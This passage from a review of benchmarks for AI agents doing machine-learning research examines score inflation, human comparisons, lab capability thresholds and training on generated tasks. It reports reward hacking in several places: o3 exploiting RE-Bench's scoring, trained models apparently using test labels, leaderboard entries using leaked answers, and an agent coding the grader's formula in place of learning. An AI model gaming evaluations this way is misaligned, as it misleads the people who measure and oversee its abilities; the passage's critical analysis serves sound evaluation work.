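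The half of the claim about hyperparameters is weaker. On 3-SAT the agent writes a rule for choosing variables, and in the three games it writes a strategy, so four of the 13 tasks have hardly anything to tune. Raising CIFAR-10 accuracy from 50% to 89.5% in 30 minutes of training probably took a better network as well as better settings. "Known methods" would describe these improvements more accurately than "better hyperparameters".

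How substantial the improvements were depends on the comparison. Halving a language model's perplexity is a substantial improvement over the baseline, but 89.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is ordinary compared with the best published results.

The claim that the models invented nothing is much easier to believe. A new algorithm that worked would have stood out to 17 machine-learning researchers, and Lyu and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models. But MLGym gave its agents little reason to invent anything. Their instructions were to get the best possible score, they had 50 steps, and on most tasks a well-known recipe easily beat the baseline. A human engineer would also have used the recipe. So the absence of new methods is good evidence of how these agents behaved by default, but weaker evidence that they couldn't have invented one.

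### The best of several noisy scores

Two steps in MLGym push its scores upward by selecting the highest of several results that depend partly on luck. Agents can use `validate` to choose between versions by their test scores, and Nathani and colleagues then report the best of four runs.

The size of this effect is easy to work out if the runs are equally good and differ only by normally distributed noise. Let Φ(*x*) be the chance that one run scores less than *x* standard deviations above the average. The chance that all *n* runs do so is Φ(*x*)ⁿ, and from this one can calculate the average value of the best run:

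| Number of runs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best, in standard deviations above the average | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.25 |

So reporting the best of four runs adds about one standard deviation to the score. If an agent also validates five equally good versions in each run, the best of the 20 scores gains 1.87 standard deviations. Going from four scores to 20 therefore adds less than going from one to four. Newer models have exploited this effect deliberately by rerunning nearly identical training programs.

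This matters more on noisier tasks. On CIFAR-10, where the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, taking the best of four adds only about 0.3 points.

Scores on reinforcement learning tasks are far noisier. One of the trained models that Cai and colleagues tested averaged 41.2 on Breakout over three runs, with a standard deviation of 7.4. The best of four such runs would average 48.9, just above the baseline of 48.8. Under MLGym's rules, this agent would count as improving on the baseline about half the time, even though its typical run makes the program clearly worse.

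The 3-SAT ranking is mostly noise too. The best times of o1-preview, GPT-4o and Llama are within 0.14 seconds of one another, but when Cai and colleagues ran an untrained Qwen3 model three times, its times had a standard deviation of 0.36 seconds.

The same goes for o1-preview's overall lead. Its AUP is 0.008 higher than Claude's, averaged over 13 tasks. That makes a total difference of about 0.10, equivalent to a factor of 1.27 on a single task. If Claude's best Mountain Car score had been 46 instead of 36, the two models would have tied. One untrained Qwen3 model had a standard deviation of 24 on that task. The data support placing o1-preview, Claude and Gemini well ahead of Llama and GPT-4o, but not ranking the top three.

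Taking the best of four runs also favors erratic models. Suppose one model averages 80 with a standard deviation of 5, and another averages 84 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second model is better, but its best of four will average 84.5, while the first model's will average 85.2. This could have helped o1-preview. The other four models ran at *temperature* 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next token every time, while o1-preview allowed only a temperature of 1, which adds randomness. Its four runs may therefore have varied more. It's unclear whether this happened, because the published scores include neither the averages nor the spread of the four runs.

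The best of four runs is still a reasonable measure of what a model can achieve when someone runs it several times and keeps the best result. But that person should choose the result with a validation set, not the test set. Looking at best submissions instead of best attempts doesn't solve the problem, since agents had already seen test scores when they decided what to submit. An average over runs is better for comparing models. Lyu and colleagues report averages over several random starting points for their noisiest tasks.

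### Scores of newer models

Few teams have published MLGym scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, and the project's web page covers only the original five. Cai and colleagues include OpenAI's GPT-5 only in a comparison of how often agents beat the baseline. Their detailed scores are for models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

Even these small models match the best results of 2024 on some tasks. In Battle of the Sexes, the untrained Qwen3 models averaged about 1.445, while o1-preview's best of four was 1.444. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they averaged 2.62 to 2.63, while the best of the five earlier models reached 2.632. However, the untrained 8-billion-parameter model produced no valid result on CIFAR-10, Fashion MNIST, MNLI or Breakout in any of its three runs.

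Some of the trained models' scores are suspiciously high. On CIFAR-10, the trained 8-billion-parameter model had two valid runs out of three and an average accuracy of 0.667, with the invalid run counted as zero, so both valid runs must have scored 100%. No published network classifies all 10,000 test images correctly, and some of the official labels are wrong, so a perfect score most likely means the agent's program used the test labels. Variants of the trained models also scored exactly 100% on Fashion MNIST, and one reached a captioning score of 0.9, three times the best score among the five models from 2024.

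Some of the game scores are also suspicious. Several trained models averaged exactly 2.0000 in Battle of the Sexes, and one averaged 5.0000 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, against opponents that are supposed to choose partly at random. Better strategies might explain the trained models' more modest gains, such as an average of 1.80 in Battle of the Sexes, but they are less likely to explain the round numbers.

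## RE-Bench and MLE-bench: agents compared with people

MLGym has no human scores, so its results don't show how the language model that o1-preview trained compares with what a person could produce. Two benchmarks from late 2024 do include a human comparison. For RE-Bench, released in November, METR had experts attempt the same tasks as the agents under a time limit. OpenAI's MLE-bench, released in October, takes its human results from past Kaggle competitions.

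### Seven tasks and an eight-hour limit

RE-Bench has seven tasks, all closer to the daily work of an AI company than Battle of the Sexes is:

- **Optimize LLM Foundry:** make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing what it does.
- **Optimize a kernel:** write a fast program for one particular calculation on a graphics processor.
- **Scaling law experiment:** use small training runs to predict the best settings for a much larger run that there is no budget to try.
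- **Fix embedding:** repair a language model in which somebody has scrambled the layer that turns tokens into numbers.
- **Restricted architecture:** build a model that fills in missing words without some of the usual operations, such as division.
- **Fine-tune GPT-2:** train a small 2019 model to answer questions better.
- **Rust contests:** write a scaffold that gets an older model to solve programming problems in the language Rust.

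The raw results are in different units, so METR rescales them. The starting program scores 0, and a reference solution that a person wrote scores 1:

normalised score = (result − start) / (reference − start).

A score of 1 is therefore not the maximum or the average expert's score, and the size of a score above 1 depends on the units. In Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the fine-tuning script took 300 seconds at the start, 94 in the human reference solution and 47 after Gemini had worked on it. Gemini's score would be 253/206, or 1.23, if runtime were measured in seconds, and 1.60 if the logarithm of the runtime were used. Google DeepMind calls the result "double" the human baseline, which matches the plain ratio of 94 to 47.

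The human scores come from 71 eight-hour attempts by more than 60 experts, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), so each task has only about ten attempts. METR told the experts to get the best score they could in the eight hours and let them use AI tools. METR acknowledges in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that these tools may have raised the human scores.

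### Why the winner depends on the clock

The best agents of 2024 scored about four times as high as the experts when given two hours. The experts were slightly ahead at eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents at 32 hours. Stanford HAI adds that agents could write one kind of GPU program faster than any of the experts.

The time budget is the time limit per run multiplied by the number of runs, and only the best run counts. Human attempts lasted eight hours each, so a human score at 32 hours is the best of four people's attempts. An agent can divide the same 32 hours into 16 two-hour runs or 64 half-hour runs.

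The split matters because taking the best of several attempts raises a score, as it did in MLGym. Going from eight hours to 32, people go from one attempt to the best of four, which adds 1.03 standard deviations if the runs on each side vary by the same amount. Agents on two-hour runs go from the best of four to the best of sixteen, which adds only 0.74, because the first four attempts already gave them most of the benefit. So people would gain ground between eight and 32 hours just from taking the best of more attempts. Their lead at 32 hours is good evidence that the best of four experts beat the best of many agent runs, but much weaker evidence that people keep improving over a long project while agents stall.

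The agents' lead at two hours has a similar problem. The human score at two hours comes from partway through an eight-hour attempt. Someone with eight hours may sensibly spend the first few reading the code and have almost nothing to show after two, so a score four times as high can still be low. Agents also pace themselves to some extent. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) describes an agent that ran under several time limits with almost identical prompts. Its score at any given hour varied significantly with the total time it had been told it had. A fair two-hour comparison would need experts who knew they had two hours.

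Agents don't always use all the time and budget they have. In Kirgis and colleagues' test of open-ended research, both agents spent less than half of their model budget, although they could check the budget at any time. One declared its project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected its paper again.

An hour of an agent's time also isn't much like an hour of a person's, because many runs can go on at once. Sixteen two-hour runs can finish in two hours, so a company that wants a result today may prefer agents even at a total time budget where people score higher.

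### Kaggle medals

In *MLE-bench*, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) avoided the cost of recruiting experts by using finished Kaggle competitions. They started with 5,673, cut these to 586 by excluding those Kaggle had vetted less carefully, and picked 75 by hand. They judged that, not counting training time, an experienced engineer would need less than two hours to produce a sensible solution for 22 of the 75 and more than ten hours for 15.

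In MLE-bench, the agent gets a competition's description and data but no starting program. It has 24 hours and one graphics processor to produce a file of predictions. It can check whether the file is in the right format but, unlike in MLGym, can't see its score before submitting.

OpenAI then works out where the file would have placed on the competition's final leaderboard, and whether it would have won a medal under Kaggle's rules:

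| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% |

MLE-bench's main score is the share of attempts that win any medal. A medal can mean beating 90% of the teams in a large competition or 60% in a small one.

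The best system in the first experiments, o1-preview with a scaffold called AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of attempts and beat the median team in 29.4%. It averaged seven gold medals per pass through the benchmark, and Chan and colleagues note that a person needs five to qualify as a Kaggle Grandmaster. They also caution against reading too much into that comparison, because some of the 75 competitions never awarded medals, the test data differ from the originals, and the agents often had newer methods than the human competitors. The human competitors, however, often had weeks or months and could see a provisional score up to five times a day.

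The score depended heavily on the scaffold. GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with AIDE, 4.4% with the general-purpose scaffold OpenHands, and 0.8% with the scaffold from MLAgentBench. AIDE was built for Kaggle competitions and keeps prompting the model to improve its solution until time runs out. With the other two scaffolds, agents often stopped early, sometimes within minutes.

### More attempts and more hours

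With eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview won at least one medal in 34.1% of them, about twice the 16.9% it achieved with a single attempt. If its chance of a medal had been 16.9% in every competition, eight attempts would have been enough in 77% of them. So its chances must have varied widely between competitions. It could win a medal fairly often in some and hardly ever in many others, where more attempts don't help much.

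GPT-4o gained less from extra hours on a single attempt than from fresh starts. When Chan and colleagues gave it 100 hours instead of 24, its score rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. With six separate attempts, totalling 144 hours, it scored 17.0%. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because a medal in any of the six attempts counted, whereas in the 100-hour run AIDE had to pick its own best solution. It sometimes picked badly, and the number of medals rose and fell over the 100 hours.

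Later systems still win most of their medals early. *ScienceFlow* (2026), a report on one such system, counts at least one medal in 54 of the 75 competitions over three runs. It had already won medals in 35 of them by the four-hour mark. (The total of 54, or 72%, is a best-of-three figure and shouldn't be set beside scores that average over single runs.)

### Did the models remember the solutions?

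Winning Kaggle solutions and many of the datasets are public. In early experiments, Chan and colleagues found that the base version of GPT-4 could recite several rows of data from a well-known beginners' competition, so they checked for copying in four ways.

The simplest check was a program that compared each agent's code with the competition's 50 top public notebooks. The rules disqualify any submission more than 60% similar to one of them. A second program used GPT-4o to search the agents' logs for rule-breaking, such as writing predictions by hand instead of training a model. Neither check found a violation in the results.

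The third check tested whether familiarity with a competition helped GPT-4o in subtler ways. For each competition, the team measured the probability that GPT-4o's base model gave to the text of the main page and the five most popular discussion posts, which often explain the winning approaches. A model tends to give higher probability to text it saw in training. GPT-4o did no better on the competitions that seemed most familiar to it. Finally, the team rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove names and other identifying clues. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the disguised versions and 8.5% with the originals.

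These sensible checks make it unlikely that GPT-4o was mostly reciting solutions, but they can't rule out a smaller effect. The standard error on the disguised version was one percentage point, and GPT-4o may have been able to recognize a competition from its dataset even when the description was disguised. The checks also can't rule out that GPT-4o had absorbed general strategies from thousands of Kaggle posts, though human competitors do the same. Chan and colleagues don't guarantee that their findings hold for later models, which have the high scores.

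### Where the two benchmarks stand in late 2026

RE-Bench has little room left to measure improvement if agents are scored only as pass or fail. METR's pass mark is the average score of experts who spent seven to nine hours on the task. Claude Opus 4.5 had a pass rate of 62% and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of 97%, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which takes the figures from METR's published logs. METR also used RE-Bench tasks in its wider collection of timed tasks. By early 2026, an expanded version of that collection also had little room left to measure improvement, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026).

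The continuous score has no ceiling and can still distinguish between models. Google DeepMind gives Gemini 3 Pro an average of 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27, so by early 2026 the average was above the human reference solutions. But the method favours the model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company runs each task 24 times, for two hours each, then repeatedly draws 16 runs at random and takes the best score from each draw. It leaves out two tasks that need internet access. On the scaling law task it uses the average run instead of the best, because the agent never sees its score there and so couldn't have chosen its best run.

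High scores on RE-Bench also need checking by hand. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a post on LessWrong, recounts METR's finding that some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the scoring environment instead of doing the work. The post describes the fine-tuning script as the easiest task to cheat on, and this is the task on which Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time to 47 seconds. Someone should read a script that fast line by line, although none of this is evidence that Gemini cheated.

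MLE-bench has lasted better. On the leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-bench* repository, the top score rose from 17.1% in October 2024 to 77.8% in February 2026. The developers of the top two entries acknowledge that their agents used leaked test answers, and OpenAI flags both entries. Two systems share the best unflagged score, 61.3%, which is still more than three times the October 2024 record. But OpenAI flags an entry only when its developers disclose the problem, so unflagged entries may also have used leaked answers.

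The leaks are mistakes in the benchmark. For instance, in a competition about requests for free pizza, one column of the data reveals whether each request succeeded. OpenAI lists four competitions where the files leak labels or make a near-perfect score easy, and plans to fix them in a second version. Four competitions out of 75 can account for at most 5.3 percentage points, so they can't explain the whole 16-point gap between the top entry and the best unflagged one.

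Scores still depend heavily on the scaffold. Unflagged systems built mainly on the same model, Gemini 3 Pro, range from 50.7% to 61.3%. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) also reports that one model's performance can differ dramatically between scaffolds. The climb from 17% to 61% therefore reflects progress in both models and scaffolds, and the leaderboard doesn't show how much each contributed.

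MLE-bench still separates some of the best systems. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) sorted each benchmark's top ten systems into *tiers*, groups whose members differ by no more than chance would allow. The top ten on MLE-bench form four tiers, while those on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the software problems in SWE-bench, form only one, so their order means very little. Dong and colleagues also tried giving partial credit and extra credit for beating the gold-medal score. This helped on some other benchmarks, but it made the MLE-bench ranking less clear because a few competitions with extreme scores dominated.

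*MLE-World* (2026), a paper on predicting the outcomes of experiments, gives reasons to doubt medals as a measure of performance. A version of AIDE won gold in six of 51 runs (11.8%) and a rival method in three of 51 (5.9%), yet the rival produced more valid submissions and placed about ten percentiles higher on average. Medals can also be arbitrary. In one competition, 150 teams had a perfect score of 1.0, so a submission that scored 0.99996 won no medal. These results are compatible with the comparison by Dong and colleagues, because medals can separate systems that differ widely in performance over 74 competitions and still fail to separate close variants of one system on a much smaller set.

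### Above the human level at what?

An agent that beats the average expert on RE-Bench can start with someone else's code, a clear goal and a score to improve, and make more progress than a skilled person makes in a working day. This ability is valuable because much of the work of building AI systems has this form. In 2024, agents could do this only with short time budgets.

But in both benchmarks, as in MLGym, people had already chosen the question and the measure of success. Chan and colleagues write that real AI research may have no clear problem statement, and that working out the data and the metric is part of the job. Neither benchmark tests that part, so their scores are not evidence of whether agents can do it.

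The human level also depends on who was tested and how well they knew the code. A researcher who has spent a year on a training script might well beat both the agent and an expert who first saw the script that morning.

Even when the goal and metric are fixed, success may not carry over to a neighbouring field. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) tested AIDE and two other scaffolds from the MLE-bench leaderboard on medical-imaging challenges, using GPT-5, Gemini and Claude models. Systems of this kind win medals in MLE-bench's seemingly similar competitions, but most of their submissions here ranked in the 0th percentile of human entrants because they lacked both medical knowledge and engineering skill. Newer models would presumably do better.

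### How laboratories judge AI research ability

Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI companies could use MLE-bench to decide when a model had become dangerously good at AI research. Companies publish such judgements in *system cards* or *model cards*, the documents that come with a new model and describe how it was tested.

Google DeepMind still relied on RE-Bench in February 2026. One of its danger thresholds is a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Google DeepMind reasons that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what researchers do, so a model that scores low on it is unlikely to speed up AI research much. That argument is sound but applies only to low scores, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 1.27 is above the human reference. Google DeepMind still places the model below the alert level that precedes the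 threshold. The model card gives no number for that level, so outsiders can't tell how close Gemini came.

Anthropic has moved further from benchmarks. Its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview still includes task-based tests, with a note on reward hacking, but it also includes an internal survey and examples of where the model fell short of Anthropic's research staff. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research, mainly because staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model, and said it was "inherently difficult to make its basis legible".

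Anthropic can clear a model by showing that it is clearly weaker than the company's best. It cleared Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 "on every automated evaluation" (Anthropic, 2026). To clear Mythos 5 itself, Anthropic compared the model with its own engineers and with the trend of earlier models, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The *Claude Fable 5* summary adds that outside testing by METR was consistent with the result. So automated tests can show that one model is weaker than another, but the judgement about the strongest model rests largely on what people at the company have seen it do.

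Anthropic's later assessments are similar. In July, it described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research and "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. In the card for Mythos 5.1, it rated that model "well below" these staff.

Daily use covers what the benchmarks leave out, such as choosing a question or noticing that a project has gone wrong. But relying on it makes Anthropic, which builds and sells the model, the main judge of whether the model has reached the threshold. Outsiders can't repeat six months of work inside the company the way they can rerun RE-Bench.

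## Training models on generated research tasks

MLGym's 13 tasks are too few to train agents on, and a team that trained on them could no longer use them as a test. The number of tasks seems to matter. In *ML-Agent* (2025), reinforcement learning on three, six and nine machine-learning tasks raised a model's average gain on unseen tasks from nearly zero to about 3%, 6% and 16% respectively. Writing such tasks by hand is slow, so Cai and colleagues had a language model write them.

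### How GPT-5 wrote 555 tasks

Cai and colleagues asked GPT-5 for machine-learning topics in batches of 20, listing earlier topics in the prompt to avoid repeats. For each of 1,000 topics, GPT-5 proposed a task, a measure of success and, where the task needed one, a dataset. After a program looked for the datasets on Hugging Face, a site where people share data and models, 914 topics remained. Given a few rows of the real data, GPT-5 then wrote a baseline program, a scoring script and the configuration file that MLGym needs.

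Many of the tasks did not work at first. GPT-5 tried each one once, and if the attempt crashed or returned no finite score, it either repaired the code using the error message or started again. The software chose between these at random, because repair alone tended to preserve a flawed design and restarting threw away useful work. In the end, 555 tasks ran from start to finish, and the team discarded the other 359.

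This check shows that a task runs, but not that it makes sense. A scoring script that computes the wrong number still passes, as long as the number is finite. *RSI-Forge* (2026) reports that human experts reviewed 90 of its 210 research environments, which were generated from published papers.

### Toolformer's method with a teacher

GPT-5 then attempted each task up to 256 times, producing about 34,000 runs, an average of 61 per task. The team cut these to about 17,000. Of the filters they compared, keeping only runs that beat the baseline worked best. They also dropped runs longer than 32,768 tokens, roughly 35% of the total, because a model trained on shortened runs did worse. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to reproduce GPT-5's reasoning and commands.

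These are Toolformer's steps, applied to whole runs instead of single tool calls. But GPT-J generated its own examples, whereas the Qwen3 models copied a much stronger teacher, so their gains show that small models can pick up a larger model's habits, not that a model can improve itself this way.

To test how much the results depended on GPT-5, Cai and colleagues had Qwen3-32B attempt the same 555 tasks. It produced 6,000 trajectories, of which 2,100 passed the filter. Training on these raised the average AUP, MLGym's summary score, by 0.030 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.035 for the 14-billion one. The larger model improved in all three repetitions. The smaller one gained 0.171 in one repetition, lost 0.081 in another and stayed level in the third, so its average gain is weak evidence of improvement. The experiment suggests that a weaker teacher can help too, though GPT-5 had written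 all the tasks.

### What the students gained

The table shows the mean and standard deviation over three runs of each test for the models trained with GPT-5 as the teacher. AUP is a relative score, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

| Qwen3 model | MLGym AUP before | MLGym AUP after | MLAgentBench before | MLAgentBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.911 ± 0.010 | 0.963 ± 0.024 | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 0.101 ± 0.100 |
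| 8B | 0.892 ± 0.037 | 0.973 ± 0.066 | 0.044 ± 0.077 | 0.215 ± 0.212 |
| 14B | 0.929 ± 0.020 | 0.984 ± 0.036 | 0.126 ± 0.127 | 0.420 ± 0.193 |

On MLGym, the smallest model's gain is about 3.5 standard errors, and the other two models' gains are about 2. With only three repetitions on each side, a gap smaller than about three standard errors could plausibly be due to chance. All three sizes improved, though, and when the team retrained the two larger models from three different random seeds, AUP rose by 0.039 and 0.036 on average. The effect is probably real, but smaller than the gains in the table.

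Most of the gain from training seems to come from producing valid results more often. Each model made 39 runs on MLGym, three on each of 13 tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model produced a valid result in 21 runs before training and 38 after, and the 14-billion-parameter model went from 29 to 38. Training helped less consistently on tasks that a model could already finish. The largest model's average score on Breakout fell from 48.1 to 39.8, and its 3-SAT solver slowed from 11.6 to 12.9 seconds.

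The smallest model may have learned mainly to run the supplied program and submit the result. After training, it scored 0.880 on house prices and 0.280 on captions in every run, almost exactly the baselines. On MNLI, its accuracy fell from 83% to 54%, just above the baseline of 52.5%. This is still progress, because the model had often submitted nothing valid before training. Its scores include none of the suspicious 100% results on image tasks that inflate the larger models' gains.

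The MLAgentBench results cover five tasks. For the two smaller models, the spread is about as large as the gain. The 14-billion-parameter model improved in all three repetitions, which is the best evidence that the training carries over to tasks with different code and scoring.

Cai and colleagues also tested the models on AutoResearch, where an agent improves the training script of a small language model. The trained agents scored 5% better than the baseline models because their first attempts used better hyperparameters. The paper attributes this to "creative reasoning", but choosing good settings at the first attempt is closer to recalling settings known to work.

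The paper acknowledges that some of the gain on MLGym may come from familiarity, since the student models had practised in the same interface. The team found that the generated tasks shared no eight-word sequence with the two main benchmarks, and that only six of the 555 tasks closely resembled an MLGym task. But they compared names and descriptions, not the datasets. The prompt used to generate tasks with GPT-5 listed CIFAR-10 and the IMDb film reviews as example datasets, and both appear in the tests.

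### The tasks GPT-5 never improved

GPT-5 beat the baseline every time on 175 of the 555 tasks and some of the time on another 185. On 123 it produced valid results but never beat the baseline, and on the remaining 72 it never produced a valid result.

A filter that keeps only runs above the baseline removes every trajectory from those last 195 tasks, 35% of the total. The student could still become more reliable than its teacher, GPT-5, because if GPT-5 succeeds on a task in one attempt out of ten, the student trains only on the successful attempt. But it gets no examples of how to solve the tasks where GPT-5 always failed, and imitation doesn't reward it for finding solutions of its own.

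Reinforcement learning could make some use of these tasks because it needs a score rather than a successful example. On the 123 tasks with valid results, a graded score can distinguish a poor attempt from a slightly better one. The other 72 tasks provide no training signal if every attempt scores zero.

It's also unclear how many of the 195 are hard research problems. Cai and colleagues take them as a sign that the tasks reach the limit of GPT-5's ability. Some may instead have a baseline that can't be improved or a faulty scoring script, and the automatic check wouldn't have caught either problem.

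### When each reward costs a training run

In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, a program can check an answer almost instantly, but a machine-learning agent's answer is a program that trains a model, so the agent gets its reward only after compute has been spent on that training.

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* reports that programs written for 60 MLE-bench competitions take an average of 196 seconds to run. If a model made eight attempts at a task and ran 20 programs in each, one small adjustment to the model would require almost nine hours of computing. Running the attempts in parallel would shorten the wait but use the same amount of computing.

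In the paper, a team at Meta made the datasets tiny. Language models turned the 60 competitions into 848 new tasks with 50 to 200 examples each. In one, the agent rates road damage from generated pictures whose labels follow a hidden formula. The average running time fell to 14 seconds, which would cut the nine hours to under 40 minutes.

They then tested the trained models on 22 real competitions that had not served as seeds. Qwen3-8B won medals in five instead of three, Qwen3-14B in five instead of four, and a 30-billion-parameter version in six instead of three. The paper's largest relative improvement over imitation, 66.9%, is an increase from three medals to five.

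The comparison with imitation is more interesting. The team also fine-tuned the same models on Claude's trajectories for the 60 original competitions. On another Kaggle-based benchmark with an unfamiliar scaffold, this cut the 30-billion-parameter model's rate of valid submissions from 71.0% to 17.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 83.9%. Imitation can evidently teach a model the routine of one scaffold without teaching it how to work in another. (The reward in this experiment strongly favoured execution, with 0.4 of a possible 1.0 for using the right format and producing a valid file.)

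Long running times also distort what the agent learns. While one program trains for ten minutes, another worker can finish ten one-minute programs, so fast programs contribute ten times as many updates. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, observed this on the free-pizza competition from MLE-bench, where their agent settled on a simple model that ran in under a second, although slower programs scored higher. They corrected this by multiplying each update by the program's running time. They also gave partial credit for stages such as loading the data.

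After training, their 3-billion-parameter model had the best score on 8 of 12 Kaggle tasks, ahead of much larger models that worked from prompts alone. The comparison favored the trained model, though. The team trained a separate copy for each task, for one to three days on eight graphics processors, and reported the best of 128 programs. The training reward came from the same grader as the final score, and the prompted models could not see that grader's scores. In an earlier experiment, one agent stopped using machine learning on a task that involved finding the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment. It coded the scoring formula and searched the test texts for the phrase that fitted best.

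Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, put an explicit price on time. Their agent learns from

*r* − ρ · δ,

where *r* is the score, δ is the running time and ρ is an estimate of how much score the agent could earn per unit of time. A slow program now has to be good enough to justify the wait. With the same total time, this beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 19.2% across 20 of 22 MLE-bench tasks.

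Another option is to predict the result of an experiment instead of running it. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026), an untrained copy of the agent's own model reads each program and estimates its score. The software still runs about one group of attempts in ten and uses the results to correct the estimates. For a 9-billion-parameter model, this cut training from 1,174 GPU-hours to 349. On unseen Kaggle tasks, the model averaged the 10th percentile of human entrants before training, the 19th after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the 22nd after training mostly on predictions.

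### Better execution or better ideas?

Such training has clearly improved agents' execution. Some evidence suggests that it can also teach them to choose their next experiment more wisely, but none of these studies shows that it has taught an agent to invent better methods.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, tried to train a model directly to come up with research ideas. A Qwen3 model proposed changes to a training program in plain language, and other software wrote the code and ran it. Only the Qwen3 model learned from the results. On one problem, a single batch of 128 ideas needed 1,024 graphics processors.

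The average reward rose, but the best reward in each batch did not. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas used one of two standard tricks, swapping one normalisation layer for another or averaging saved copies of the model. By the end, 119 did. Complicated ideas often crashed and received no reward, so the model learned to propose ideas that were easy to implement. On the other problem, average accuracy rose from 25.3% to 34.3%, still below the baseline's 48.0%, since each failed idea counted as zero. A higher average is useful to an engineer who needs every attempt to work, but it matters less in research, where one excellent idea can justify many failures.

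In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), a model learned from community feedback to propose follow-up ideas with "higher potential impact". This does not show that the ideas work. Si and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models' ideas looked convincing but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out.

The evidence for better choices comes from experiments in which one model makes the choices and another carries them out. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to direct OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The model had an hour to reproduce a figure from a published paper without seeing it, and a language-model judge scored the attempt against a rubric. On papers outside its training set, the trained model scored 8% higher than Codex working alone. It more often tested the mechanism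 a paper described instead of writing code that produced the expected curve. This is better scientific practice, but reproducing existing results is Level 0 on the MLGym scale.

In *Learning What to Investigate Next* (Samanta, Efroni and colleagues, 2026), one model read the record so far and wrote instructions for the next investigation, and a separate agent carried them out. The team trained the first model on three kinds of problem: finding formulas that fit data, discovering physical laws and improving neural networks. After training, the model and agent together solved 63 of 100 formula problems, up from 50. They also solved 84 of 100 problems that involved working out causal networks, up from 76, although the model had practised only forecasting progress on that kind of problem, not choosing investigations. Better coding can't explain these gains, because the team didn't train the agent.

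These gains are modest for 100 problems, and other results were weaker. The trained model's neural networks beat the untrained model's in 55 of 100 pairings, which could easily happen by chance. A version trained only on causal networks got much worse at them, solving 48 instead of 76.

The changes in behaviour are more encouraging. The share of runs with an experiment that could distinguish between competing explanations rose from 16.8% to 28.0%, and the share that kept trying small variants of an unproductive idea fell from 33.5% to 18.8%. A language model classified the runs, and Samanta and colleagues caution that these changes don't prove the new habits caused the better scores. But giving up on a failing approach is part of research judgement, and this is the most direct evidence so far that training can improve that judgement, at least on problems that people have chosen and a program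 can score.

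## Tests that ask agents to match a published method

An agent can beat a baseline without having a new idea, usually by applying a method it has read about. A stricter kind of test withholds a published method from the agent. The agent gets the problem, the scoring program and earlier methods, and it succeeds if its own method does as well as the withheld one, even if the two differ. On MLGym's scale this is Level 2, and a method that clearly beat the published one could count as Level 3.

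These tests often report how much of the published gain an agent achieved:

share of the gain = (agent − baseline) / (published method − baseline).

If the baseline solves 60% of a set of problems and the published method solves 70%, an agent whose method solves 61.5% has achieved 15% of the gain. RE-Bench normalises scores in the same way, but with a reference solution in place of a published method. This measure is unreliable when the published gain is small. If the published method is only one point better than the baseline, half a point of luck adds 50 percentage points to the agent's share of the gain.

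### Competitions and recent papers

MLRC-Bench (2025) takes seven tasks from machine-learning research competitions. One asks for a way to make a trained model forget chosen examples without retraining it from scratch. The best agent, an experimental Gemini model in MLAgentBench's scaffold, closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the top human entry. A language model also rated how innovative the agents' ideas were, but its ratings poorly predicted how well the ideas worked.

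AIRS-Bench (2026), whose developers include some of MLGym's, draws 20 tasks from recent papers. Agents beat the published result on four of them and fell short on the other 16. The four wins don't necessarily involve new methods, since a well-tuned combination of known ones could also beat a published result. Lyu and colleagues compared their own MLS-Bench with 19 other benchmarks and classed AIRS-Bench as one that doesn't test for new methods.

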